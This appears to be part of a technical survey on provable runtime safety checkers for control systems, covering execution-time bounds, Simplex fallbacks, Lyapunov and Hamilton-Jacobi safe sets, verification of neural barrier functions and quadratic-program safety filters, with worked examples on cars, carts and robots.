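A neural network of fixed size performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, which makes its control flow easy to analyse. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) generates plain C code from a trained network and bounds each layer's execution time separately. For an image-recognition network based on GoogLeNet, the bounds add up to 29 billion cycles, or 29 s at 1 GHz, so a checker would need a far smaller network. Spreading the layers over four cores reduces the total by only 8 per cent, because two large layers have to run one after the other.

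They also calculated the bound for a different ARM processor, because their analysis tool did not support the chip on which they ran the code. They treated interference between cores as a margin to be added. On the chip they used, one layer took much longer in one of ten runs than in the other nine.

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by designing the processor for predictable timing. In *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025), each core uses only its own memory, and a separate management core moves data in and out on a precomputed schedule. Main memory access times still vary, so the schedule must allow for the slowest access. The design suits ordinary feed-forward networks, but not networks that choose which parts to run based on the input.

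A GPU offers far more computing power, but its manufacturer does not disclose how the hardware orders kernels, the programs that run on it in parallel. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) bounds the running time of a whole task by forcing groups of kernels to run in a set order. The calculation assumes that the longest running time of each kernel is already known, but this time is itself hard to prove on a GPU.

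Some of the variation comes from the ordinary processor that starts each GPU computation and waits for the result. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA engineers removed that processor from the loop. In a camera-to-display system, this cut the variation in total delay from 4.83 to 0.66 ms. That is a large practical gain for a GPU-based checker, but the measurement doesn't guarantee that the variation will always stay within 0.66 ms.

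### What measurements leave unproved

Where no static bound is available, engineers often take the longest measured time and add a margin. A more careful method measures each part of the program separately and adds up the longest times along the longest path. It can cover paths that no test ran from start to finish, but a part may still run slower than measured in a cache state that the tests never produced. *Don't Do It* (2026), in the trade magazine Electronic Design, recommends combining static analysis, measurements and hardware analysis on multicore chips, because measurements alone are not enough.

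*Probabilistic Worst-Case Timing Analysis*, by Cazorla, Kosmidis and colleagues, surveys probabilistic methods, which aim for a statement such as "at most one run in a billion takes longer than 8 ms". To show this with 95 per cent confidence by counting runs would take about three billion independent runs without an overrun, or nine and a half years at ten checks a second. A common alternative is to fit a statistical distribution to the longest measured times and extrapolate.

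The reliability of the extrapolation depends on what the tests covered. If they never included 20 moving obstacles at once, the distribution can't reliably predict how long a check takes in that case. The extrapolation also assumes that the pattern in the measured times continues beyond the longest of them. Even if the figure of one in a billion is correct, with a million cars each running ten checks a second, about 36 checks an hour would take longer than 8 ms.

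### From execution time to response time

The worst-case execution time (WCET) is normally the longest the checker can take when it has the processor to itself. If more urgent tasks can interrupt the checker, one must bound its response time, which is the time from when it is ready to run until it finishes.

Suppose each task has a fixed priority and a higher-priority task always interrupts a lower one. If the checker's WCET is C, and each higher-priority task j needs at most C_j and starts at most once every T_j, the worst-case response time R satisfies

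R = C + Σ ⌈R/T_j⌉ C_j.

The brackets mean rounding up. R appears on both sides because a longer response leaves time for more interruptions. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sain, Adhikary and Dey, 2026) gives the standard solution method, which starts with R = C and keeps recalculating the right-hand side until R stops changing or exceeds the deadline.

Suppose the checker needs 4 ms of computation and has a deadline of 10 ms, but a motor-control task interrupts it for 2 ms every 5 ms. The motor-control task can interrupt once in 4 ms, which raises the checker's response time to 4 + 2 = 6 ms. It can interrupt twice in 6 ms, which raises the response time to 4 + 4 = 8 ms. It can still interrupt only twice in 8 ms, so the checker always finishes within 8 ms and meets its deadline.

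A small error in the WCET can cause a much larger error in the response time. A 6 ms checker would finish in exactly 10 ms, but a 6.1 ms checker could take 12.1 ms because the motor task could interrupt it a third time. Giving the checker the higher priority would make its response time equal to its WCET. But the motor task might then wait 4 ms and finish after 6 ms, which is longer than its 5 ms period.

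The equation holds for independent tasks on one core. Interruptions also disturb the cache, so C has to include the time to reload any cache contents the checker loses. Wilhelm and Grund note that avionics systems often avoid this by not allowing interruptions.

### Can a safety check ever miss its deadline?

Some control systems tolerate an occasional late result. A weakly-hard guarantee limits a task to at most m missed deadlines in any k consecutive runs. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) treats the usual hard deadline as the special case m = 0. An average miss rate is a much weaker guarantee, because a rate of one in a hundred would allow five misses in a row if such streaks were rare enough.

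A safety checker can miss deadlines if the safety margin covers the delay. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, with latency and control period both 0.05 s. If the checker can miss two checks in a row while the car keeps accelerating, the brakes may come on 0.1 s later, and the distance needed to approve full acceleration rises from 42.8 m to 45.7 m. Only the longest run of misses matters, whatever the value of k, because every completed check tests the whole condition again on a new measurement.

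Misses are also tolerable under default-deny, the rule that the car never executes an action not proved safe by the deadline. A late check then makes the car switch to the fallback controller, which causes a delay but keeps the car safe as long as the switch always happens on time. If neither condition holds, m must be zero.

### Which checkers are easiest to bound?

The difficulty depends mainly on whether the number of steps is known before the check starts.

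| Checker | Number of steps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic tests | Known maximum | Little on a simple processor |
| Table lookup | Small and known for an array | Slow access to a large table |
| Neural network of fixed size | Known, but often large | Reading the weights from memory; GPU timing |
| Iterative solver | Depends on the problem | Proving how many rounds it needs |
| Open-ended proof search | No useful limit in general | Finding a proof before time runs out |

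A lookup table's WCET depends on how the table is stored. Locating an entry in an array takes only a few calculations, but interpolating between grid points requires reading 2ⁿ entries for n state variables, or 64 for six. If the table is too big for the cache, engineers may have to calculate the WCET as if all 64 came from main memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) combines small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance with lookup tables. In the horizontal system, the networks cover 99.65 per cent of cases on average, which leaves the tables small enough for current avionics hardware. These tables are stored as search trees, so their WCET has to include the longest search as well as the slowest memory access.

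A small network's running time can also be quick to bound. A network with 12 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output needs 4,928 multiplications for every state. At four cycles each, these take about 0.2 ms on a 100 MHz processor, not counting memory access.

Engineers can bound a single round of an iterative solver in the same way, but the total time also depends on how many rounds the problem needs. Stopping after 50 rounds limits the time without ensuring that the solver has found a safe action. Similarly, a timer limits a proof search without ensuring that it finds a proof. The timer must leave enough time to check any proof the search has found, and the checking time is bounded only if the proof's length is.

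## What can safe sets computed in advance guarantee?

Engineers finish the hard part of the proof before deployment, when they compute a safe set for the fallback controller. The check at run time is then only an arithmetic test or a table lookup, so its running time is short and predictable.

### Simplex

Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

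In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, and the slow program sets a lower limit on performance.

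A control command is harder to judge, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Simplex therefore rejects only commands that might take the system into a state the fallback controller cannot stabilise, and allows the rest, even poor ones. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller based on Boeing's control laws for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay in states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

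The argument also depends on the software around the two controllers. Engineers have to show that the untrusted code cannot corrupt the checker or the fallback, and that both run on time. Sha's group worked on putting the fallback on a separate programmable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot affect it.

### Deriving the switching rule from a Lyapunov function

A cart on a straight track must stay within 1 m of the midpoint. Its motor can accelerate it at up to 3 m/s² in either direction. Let y be its position relative to the midpoint and w its velocity, both positive to the right. The fallback sets the acceleration to −y − 2w, which pulls the cart towards the midpoint and slows it down.

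To prove that this works from a whole set of states, engineers look for a Lyapunov function. The course text *Underactuated Robotics* describes it as a generalisation of energy: a positive function of the state that gets smaller as the system moves. For a linear system ẋ = Ax, they can try

V(x) = xᵀPx,

where P is a symmetric matrix. If P satisfies

AᵀP + PA = −Q,

then V falls at the rate xᵀQx. Engineers choose a positive definite Q, such as the identity matrix, and solve for P. For the cart, this gives

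V = 1.5y² + yw + 0.5w²,

which falls at the rate y² + w² under the fallback.

A cart that starts with V ≤ c therefore keeps V ≤ c while the fallback is in control. The states with V ≤ c form an ellipse in the plane of y and w. The largest |y| in the ellipse is √(c·(P⁻¹)₁₁), where (P⁻¹)₁₁ is the top left entry of P⁻¹. That entry is 1 here, so the largest ellipse that fits between the track limits has c = 1. Inside this ellipse, the fallback never commands more than 3 m/s², which the motor can deliver.

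The switching rule follows directly. If the control period is 0.1 s and latency is negligible, an acceleration u takes the cart to

y′ = y + 0.1w + 0.005u and w′ = w + 0.1u.

The checker approves u if the motor can deliver it and V(y′, w′) ≤ 1. Suppose the cart is 0.6 m right of the midpoint and moving right at 0.3 m/s, so V is 0.765. If the untrusted controller outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², V will be about 0.94 after one period, and the checker approves. At 2 m/s², V would reach 1.06, so the checker rejects the command and the fallback brakes at 1.2 m/s² instead, which brings V down to about 0.71.

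The proof so far assumes the fallback adjusts its command continuously, but a computer holds each command for 0.1 s. Recalculating with held commands shows that V still falls from one check to the next. The cart must also stay within the limits between checks. A cart moving outwards inside the ellipse is at most 0.82 m from the midpoint, and in one period it can get no further than about 0.83 m from it.

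Simplex designs often use linear fallbacks of this kind. For control over a network, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2013) use linear feedback to make the stable region large, and the untrusted controller must keep the system inside it.

The proof covers every state in the ellipse, but only for a cart that responds as the equations predict. If the wheels slip and deliver a quarter of the commanded acceleration, the fallback would let a cart passing the midpoint at 1.4 m/s run about 1.5 m beyond it, even though the cart was inside the ellipse at the midpoint. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha proposed an extended architecture in *RSimplex* because the original design protects against software faults, but a physical fault can change the dynamics for which engineers designed the fallback.

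The ellipse also leaves out many safe states. With full braking, the cart stops within w²/6 metres. At 0.6 m right of the midpoint, it could be moving right at up to 1.55 m/s and still stop in time, but the ellipse allows only 0.53 m/s. The ellipse covers about 48 per cent of the area of the largest safe set. A different P or fallback might cover more, but no ellipse can cover the whole set, because the set has corners.

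### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. It assigns each state x a value W(x), the smallest safety margin the system will ever have starting from x under the best possible control and the worst disturbances the model allows. If W(x) is negative, the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. The states with W(x) ≥ 0 form the largest safe set under that model.

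For a car approaching a fixed obstacle, the margin is the distance d. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, derives W for a vehicle braking in front of a wall, and the result is the familiar d − v²/(2b). Most systems have no such formula, so a program calculates W on a grid. Each grid point starts with the present margin c(x), and the program then repeats the update

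W_new(x) = min{c(x), W(x) + Δt · R(x)}.

Here R(x) is the rate at which W changes along the system's motion, with the best control against the worst disturbance. Each repetition extends the time horizon by Δt.

For the car at 60 m and 20 m/s, with a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² and steps of 0.1 s, the value starts at 60 m. The first update lowers it to 58 m because the car travels 2 m. The second lowers it to 56.05 m because the car, having braked during the first step, travels 5 cm less in the second. After about 40 updates, which cover the 4 s the car needs to stop, the value settles close to 20 m, the margin the formula gives.

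Engineers store the finished table in the car. The checker interpolates between grid points to find the value of the predicted state and approves the action if that value is high enough. The table can also supply the fallback, because the slope of W shows which control raises the margin fastest.

The stored numbers are still approximations. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) compares its solver with a standard one on a pursuit problem with four state variables. At the default settings, its solver computed an unsafe set about 7 per cent smaller than the standard solver's. The difference fell to 0.6 per cent or less when both solvers treated the edges of the grid in the same way and applied the same amount of numerical smoothing. A checker should therefore require a value somewhat above zero, and a strict guarantee needs a proved bound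 on the numerical error.

### Why the tables become too large

With 100 points per state variable and 4 bytes per entry, memory grows a hundredfold with each additional variable.

| State variables | Entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kB |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 MB |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 MB |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 40 GB |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 TB |

Computing time grows in the same way, and Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables. Faster hardware helps below that limit. On a workstation GPU, Weekly and Bayen computed a table with three variables and 51 points per variable in 9 ms, fast enough to replace the table when road or wind conditions change. With a fourth variable, the computation took 222 ms.

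Some systems avoid this problem because they split into parts that move independently. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) shows that the exact solution for such a system can be reconstructed from solutions for its parts. If six variables split into two groups of three, two 4 MB tables replace one 4 TB table. A robot whose steering affects both its position and its heading doesn't split cleanly into independent parts.

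Another option is to estimate values from random samples without a grid. *HJ-Gauss* (Molu, Renganathan and Cho, 2026) applied this to a pursuit game with 45 state variables. On problems small enough for a grid, its values differed from the grid solution by 3 to 20 per cent overall. In a game between two rockets, the errors were largest near the boundary of the unsafe set, where accuracy matters most for a safety check.

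### What happens to the guarantee in a neural network

Engineers can also train a neural network to reproduce the table. For 12 state variables, a small network takes up about 20 kB, while the table would be far too large to store. But the table's guarantee does not apply to the network, because training reduces the error at sampled states without limiting it elsewhere. Near the boundary, a small error can change the value's sign. For the car at 39 m and 20 m/s, the true value is −1 m. If the network's output is 2 m too high, it returns +1 m, and the checker approves a state from which the car cannot stop.

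Derajić designs the network to rule out part of this error. The network learns only how much to subtract from the present margin, and its output can't be negative. For the car, it would learn the stopping distance. Even if it learns this badly, the checker can't classify a state inside the obstacle as safe. But if the network underestimates the stopping distance, the checker can still approve a state where a collision is inevitable.

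To restore the full guarantee, engineers need a proved limit on the network's error across the whole region where it will operate. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) derives such a limit by bounding how far the network departs from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. If the limit for the car were 2 m, the checker could require an output of at least 2 m. The guarantee would hold again, but where the network's value is 2 m too low, the checker would reject safe states whose true value is below 4 m.

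### A precomputed check on a real robot

How well such a guarantee carries over to a physical machine depends on the model behind it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex design on a wheeled delivery robot. They compare three existing ways to obtain a switching rule:

| Approach | Work during operation | Main weakness |
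|---|---|---|
| Analytical conditions | Evaluate a precomputed formula | Too cautious if the certificate behind the formula is restrictive |
| Static sets | Test whether a state lies in a fixed set, often an ellipsoid | Too cautious for nonlinear systems |
| Proofs on demand | Compute a new proof for the current situation | The proof may not finish in time |

Jäger and colleagues' method needs little computation at run time, as static sets do, but adapts the set to the situation. The robot must stay within 1 m of a planned path, and its state consists of its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. How well a fallback can recover also depends on how sharply the path bends, and a single set that works for every bend would exclude states that are safe on the current stretch. The method therefore uses a separate precomputed set for each narrow range of curvature. During operation,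 the checker looks up which ranges occur on the path ahead and requires the predicted state to lie in all the corresponding sets.

The offline program starts with an ellipse, similar to the cart's, inside which the fallback converges to the path at every curvature. It then divides the state space into rectangular cells. For each cell and range of curvature, it encloses all possible trajectories over the next 3.5 s. The cell is safe if these trajectories all stay within 1 m of the path and enter the ellipse. Otherwise, the program splits the cell and checks the smaller cells, up to a fixed depth.

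Verifying one configuration of the fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop. Jäger and colleagues tried 24 configurations and kept two. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, and the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. The checker approves an action if either fallback could recover from the predicted state. If neither could, the fallback that passed the previous check takes over.

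This left little work for run time. Over 81,749 decisions on the robot, the checker took 0.028 ms on average, in a control period of 50 ms. The longest decision took 4.13 ms, almost 150 times the average. That figure is a measured maximum, not a WCET, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis to explain the gap between it and the average.

They first tested the design in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. In each run, a fault reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds. The checker predicted only one control period ahead. In four campaigns of 1,000 runs each, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. The proof assumes continuous steering, but the simulated robot held each command for 50 ms, so these runs add some evidence beyond the proof. Having two fallbacks made the checker slightly more permissive. On average, it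 intervened when the robot was 0.44 m from the path, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when it had only one of the fallbacks.

The one-step prediction failed in a more realistic simulation that included wheel slip and sensor noise, and it failed again on the physical robot. The table gives the largest distance from a circular path in any configuration tested. The limit was 1 m.

| Prediction | Realistic simulation | Physical robot |
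|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

With 10 steps, each fallback alone kept the physical robot within the limit. The design with both fallbacks exceeded it three times, when the checker switched to the faster fallback during a recovery. With 15 steps, there were no violations. Jäger and colleagues then used 12 steps on an urban test track, where the untrusted controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human operator. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path and needed about one brief intervention per run.

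The proof is correct for a robot that obeys the model. It covers every state in the verified cells and every curvature in the stated range, far more than any test could. In the model, the robot changes its speed and turning rate instantly, but the real robot has delays, limited acceleration and wheels that slip. It could therefore leave the safe set after the checker had approved an action, and the fallback could then take longer to recover than the proof allowed.

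Predicting further ahead makes the checker intervene earlier, which leaves room for these differences. But Jäger and colleagues chose the number of steps by testing, so it has not been proved that 15 steps are enough on a wet pavement or with a heavier load. The method also assumes, without proof, that its estimate of the path's curvature is accurate. On the physical robot, they averaged this estimate over many waypoints to suppress noise, which they note can underestimate a sharp bend.

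They suggest adding wheel slip, delays and acceleration limits to the offline proof, so that a proved margin could replace the tuned one. This would make the precomputation harder, because a Hamilton-Jacobi table for the robot would grow from 40 kB to 400 MB if the actual speed and turning rate became state variables. Engineers could instead treat the differences between commanded and actual values as a bounded disturbance, which needs no extra variables. The safe set would then be smaller, and engineers would still have to find a bound that the real robot never exceeds.

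## Can a learned barrier or Lyapunov function serve as the runtime check?

A neural network trained to copy a Hamilton-Jacobi table doesn't inherit the table's guarantee. It can still be useful if engineers can prove that it is a valid barrier function, even if it doesn't match the table. The network then defines its own safe set, which may be smaller than the table's.

A learned barrier or Lyapunov function is appealing because a small network is still quick to evaluate with a dozen state variables, when a grid would no longer fit in memory. Training doesn't need a grid either. Derajić generates training data with a tree search over the most extreme control inputs, which works for systems with up to 13 state variables. Derajić calls the resulting networks barrier candidates, because training alone doesn't prove them valid.

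### The condition to prove

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, consider systems whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input. To show that a network h is a valid barrier function, they verify two statements:

- In every unacceptable state, h(x) < 0.
- In every acceptable state with h(x) ≥ 0, some available input u satisfies ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

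The vector ∇h contains the slopes of h, so its product with the state's rate of change is the rate at which h changes. The second statement therefore means that some available action always keeps h from falling too fast. The expression is linear in u, so the verifier only has to check the extreme inputs.

For the car, the best input is full braking. Suppose the maximum deceleration is 5 m/s² and a network has learned h = d − 0.09v², when the correct formula is d − 0.1v². At 20 m/s, the network puts the boundary of the safe set at 36 m, although the car needs 40 m to stop. Checking the second statement reveals the error, because the network's h falls at 2 m/s even under full braking, and the condition does not allow h to fall at the boundary.

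A Lyapunov function belongs to one particular controller, often a second network trained together with it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give a condition for systems that move in steps. For every state x in a box-shaped region, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or the next state is still in the box and

V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), with κ > 0.

The controller therefore always moves the system from a state with V below ρ to another such state. These states form a safe set, like the cart's ellipse, and the controller can serve as the fallback. The checker predicts the next state and tests whether it is in the box and has V below ρ.

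### Why a small training error proves nothing

As with a copied table, training limits the error only at sampled states. A million samples give a thousand points per axis with two state variables but only ten with six, so a violation can easily fit between samples.

A network can also have accurate values and wrong slopes. Suppose the car's network returns the correct margin plus a ripple 1 cm high that repeats every 10 cm along the road. Its output is never wrong by more than 1 cm, but when the car brakes fully at 20 m/s, the ripple makes the output fall at up to 12.6 m/s. If α allows h to fall by at most its own value per second, the condition fails in some states where the margin is 12 m. The network is therefore not a valid barrier function, even though the car is in no danger in those states.

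### Training against a verifier

Engineers therefore alternate between training and verification, in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes it as a cycle between a learner and a verifier:

1. Train the network on sampled states. Vertovec and colleagues first teach it to separate acceptable from unacceptable states, and then gradually add a penalty for violating the second statement.
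2. Search for counterexamples by starting from many states and moving each in the direction that increases the violation.
3. If the search finds none, try to prove the conditions for the whole region.
4. Add any counterexamples to the training data and repeat.

Many researchers have done the proof with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The solver searches for a state that violates the conditions. If it shows that none exists, the network is valid. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that these solvers have exponential complexity, which is why they handle deep networks badly.

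Bound propagation is faster because it replaces each nonlinear operation with straight lines above and below it. Take the function

F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.2,

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The task is to prove F(x) > 0 for all x between −1 and 1. ReLU is never below zero, so F(x) ≥ −0.5x + 0.2. At x = 1 this bound is −0.3, which proves nothing. Splitting the interval at zero solves the problem. On the left, F is exactly −0.5x + 0.2, and on the right it is exactly 0.5x + 0.2, so it never falls below 0.2.

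This splitting is called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, applies it to formulas that combine the barrier or Lyapunov function, the controller and the world model. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a GPU. It returns a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown" if time runs out. An unknown result may mean only that the bounds were too loose, but the network still can't serve as a proved check.

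The bounds can also guide training. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train the network to improve the verifier's bound on each piece of the region, and split the pieces that remain unproved. The verifier then starts from the pieces made during training. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for an earlier method, and the verified set was 16 times larger.

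### How large are the verified functions?

For barrier functions, Vertovec and colleagues compared their bounds with the SMT solver dReal, which tools such as Fossil use to automate the whole loop of training and verification. On a network with two layers of 64 units, their method took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635 seconds. Their method verified their largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. Their slowest proof was for a network with only two layers of 64 units. It took 36 minutes and used about three million pieces, so the number of units is a poor guide to difficulty.

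The number of state variables and the treatment of time matter a great deal. The table combines results from Shi and colleagues, who use discrete-time models, with those from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), a continuous-time paper by four of the researchers behind the α,β-CROWN tutorial.

| System | State variables | Time | What the verifier proved | Verification time |
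|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | Steps | Convergence to hovering | 49 s |
| Same, without access to the full state | 8 | Steps | Convergence to hovering | 0.8 hours |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Continuous | Convergence to a small set around the upright position | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | Continuous | The state never leaves one particular set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Continuous | Nothing | – |

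Continuous time is harder because the verifier has to bound the product of the function's slopes and the system's motion, and straight lines approximate products poorly. The proof for the six-variable quadrotor therefore covers the condition only in a thin shell around the set, which is enough to show that the state can't leave.

In tests of the 12-variable quadrotor, more than a million sampled trajectories all converged, but a longer search still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition. These violations mean that this function can't be used to prove the quadrotor won't crash, but they don't show that it would.

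So the verifier now limits the number of dimensions, as the table did before, and the verified systems are only slightly larger than those a grid can handle. The eight-variable proof needed 2.7 billion pieces, far fewer than the 10¹⁶ points of a grid with 100 points per variable, and the checker doesn't have to store those pieces. But the verified set fills only about 0.1 per cent of the box that Shi and colleagues examined, while an ellipsoid touching every side of an eight-dimensional box would fill 1.6 per cent.

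Some large systems, such as platoons of vehicles, consist of similar parts. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which a proof for a small network of parts also applies to a larger network with the same structure.

### How an unverified barrier failed

In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) tested a neural barrier function whose training enforced the barrier conditions only at sampled states. A simulated robot that could drive forward and turn followed a path from a learned planner, while a filter using this function overrode inputs that appeared unsafe. The robot stayed safe in only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 runs.

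Their own design, which does not use a barrier function, was safe from every starting state in the same set. A small network with two hidden layers of eight units steers the robot along a fixed path. Before deployment, bound propagation encloses every position the robot could reach over 100 steps of 0.1 s, for all permitted starting states and disturbances. If the enclosure never touches an obstacle and ends at the goal, the path goes into a library. This took 101 seconds for one path. During operation, the robot follows the stored path closest to the one the planner proposes.

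The experiment shows that a learned barrier can fail badly, but it doesn't measure how much verification would have improved that barrier, because the safe design works differently from it. The safe design's guarantee also covers only ten seconds and the stored paths.

Testing can easily miss rarer failures. In another of their examples, a simulated quadrotor collided with an obstacle in seven of a million runs. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would find no collision 99 per cent of the time.

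### Bounding the risk when disturbances are random

The proofs so far cover disturbances only up to a fixed limit. If gusts of wind have no useful limit, engineers can instead bound the probability of failure with a supermartingale certificate. This is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next:

E[V(x_next) | x] ≤ V(x).

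The probability that V ever reaches a level λ is then at most V(x₀)/λ, where x₀ is the starting state. If each run stops as soon as V reaches λ, the average of V over all runs still can't exceed V(x₀). If a fraction p of the runs has reached λ, those runs alone contribute at least pλ to the average, so p is at most V(x₀)/λ. This holds after any number of steps. If V starts at 0.02 and the unsafe level is 1, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2 per cent.

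The bound can be exact. Suppose a robot moves one position towards or away from an edge at each step, with equal probability. It stops for good if it reaches its dock at position 0, and falls off at position 50. If V is the position divided by 50, it stays the same on average. At position 1, V is 0.02, and a robot starting there falls with a probability of exactly 2 per cent.

The condition on the average must hold for the controller that is actually running, so a proof for the fallback controller does not cover an untrusted controller that steers towards the edge. The checker can enforce the condition at run time. It approves an action only if the expected next value of V is no higher than the current one, and otherwise uses the fallback, for which engineers have proved the condition in advance. The 2 per cent bound then holds whatever the untrusted controller proposes. This test takes more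 computation than evaluating V once, because the checker must average over the possible disturbances.

Measuring V during operation also updates the bound. If V has fallen to 0.005, the remaining risk is at most 0.5 per cent, and if it has risen to 0.3, at most 30 per cent. But the check should not approve every action that keeps V below 0.02, because the untrusted controller could then bring V back up to 0.02 repeatedly, with a new risk each time. A hundred independent risks of 2 per cent combine to give a risk of about 87 per cent.

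Verification is no easier for stochastic systems. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses dReal to verify a learned function that bounds the probability of reaching a target state. The verified region was larger than with a polynomial function, but generating training data and verifying the function both remain significant challenges for systems with many variables.

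### What can still break the guarantee after verification

Rounding may make the function in the checker differ slightly from the one that was verified. With 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, the error in the car's margin would normally be tiny. But engineers often compress networks to 8-bit numbers for small processors. If an 8-bit output covers a range of 100 m, each of its 256 levels spans about 0.4 m. The engineers must then either verify the compressed network itself or bound its error and require that much extra margin.

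A continuous-time proof also assumes that the controller can respond at every instant, so the checker needs a margin for the control period. A discrete-time proof accounts for the control period but covers only the states at the end of each step, so engineers have to bound the motion between steps separately.

The proof must use the machine's actual input limits. The faulty network with h = d − 0.09v² would pass verification if the engineers assumed that the car could brake at 6 m/s². If the checker uses two barrier functions, proving each one valid does not guarantee that the car can satisfy both at once, because one obstacle may require steering left and the other steering right. The proof also does not apply to states outside the region that the verifier covered, where the network's output could be anything.

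Finally, the dynamics may change. Schoellig and colleagues explain that a proof has to account for errors in the world model, either as a bounded disturbance or as a probability. Li and colleagues give a condition for the bounded case. After each step, V must be at most (1 − κ) times its previous value, plus ν, the bound on the disturbance term. If ν/κ ≤ ρ, a state that starts in the set where V ≤ ρ stays there. For example, with κ = 0.1, ν = 0.05 and ρ = 1, a state on the boundary has V of at most 0.95 after the next step. If a heavier load raises ν to 0.2, V could rise to 1.1, which is outside the set.

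A similar gap exists if the world model is a neural network. In a benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion so that the verifier does not have to handle trigonometric functions. The proof then applies only to the small network. To extend it to the quadrotor, engineers would have to bound the difference between the network and the quadrotor's actual motion and include that bound in ν. If the difference later exceeds the bound, they need a new proof, which can take seconds or days, too long for a check during flight.

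## When can a filter that solves an optimisation problem meet a deadline?

A checker that can only approve or reject discards a proposed action even if a small change would make it safe. A safety filter instead searches for the safe action closest to the proposed one. This search is an optimisation problem, and the filter must solve a new one in every control period.

### The nearest action that satisfies a barrier condition

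Suppose the car is again 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so its margin h is 20 m. The margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), where a is the car's acceleration. If the barrier condition lets h fall by at most half its value per second, the filter may choose any acceleration with

a ≤ b(0.5h/v − 1) = −2.5 m/s².

If the untrusted controller proposes to coast, the closest permitted action is to brake at 2.5 m/s². A Simplex checker that rejected coasting would brake at the full 5 m/s².

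Now take a system with several inputs u, whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, and p barrier functions. With u_prop for the proposed action, the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖²

subject to ∇h_i(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h_i(x)) for i = 1, …, p.

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The functions f and g may be highly nonlinear, but x has already been measured when the filter runs, so the constraints are linear in the only unknown, u. The problem is therefore convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally optimal.

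With one or two barrier conditions, a formula gives the answer directly, as it did for the car. With more, the filter usually runs an iterative solver. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) explain that aerospace engineers would have to certify the solver for every possible flight scenario, and that it might still finish late or make numerical errors.

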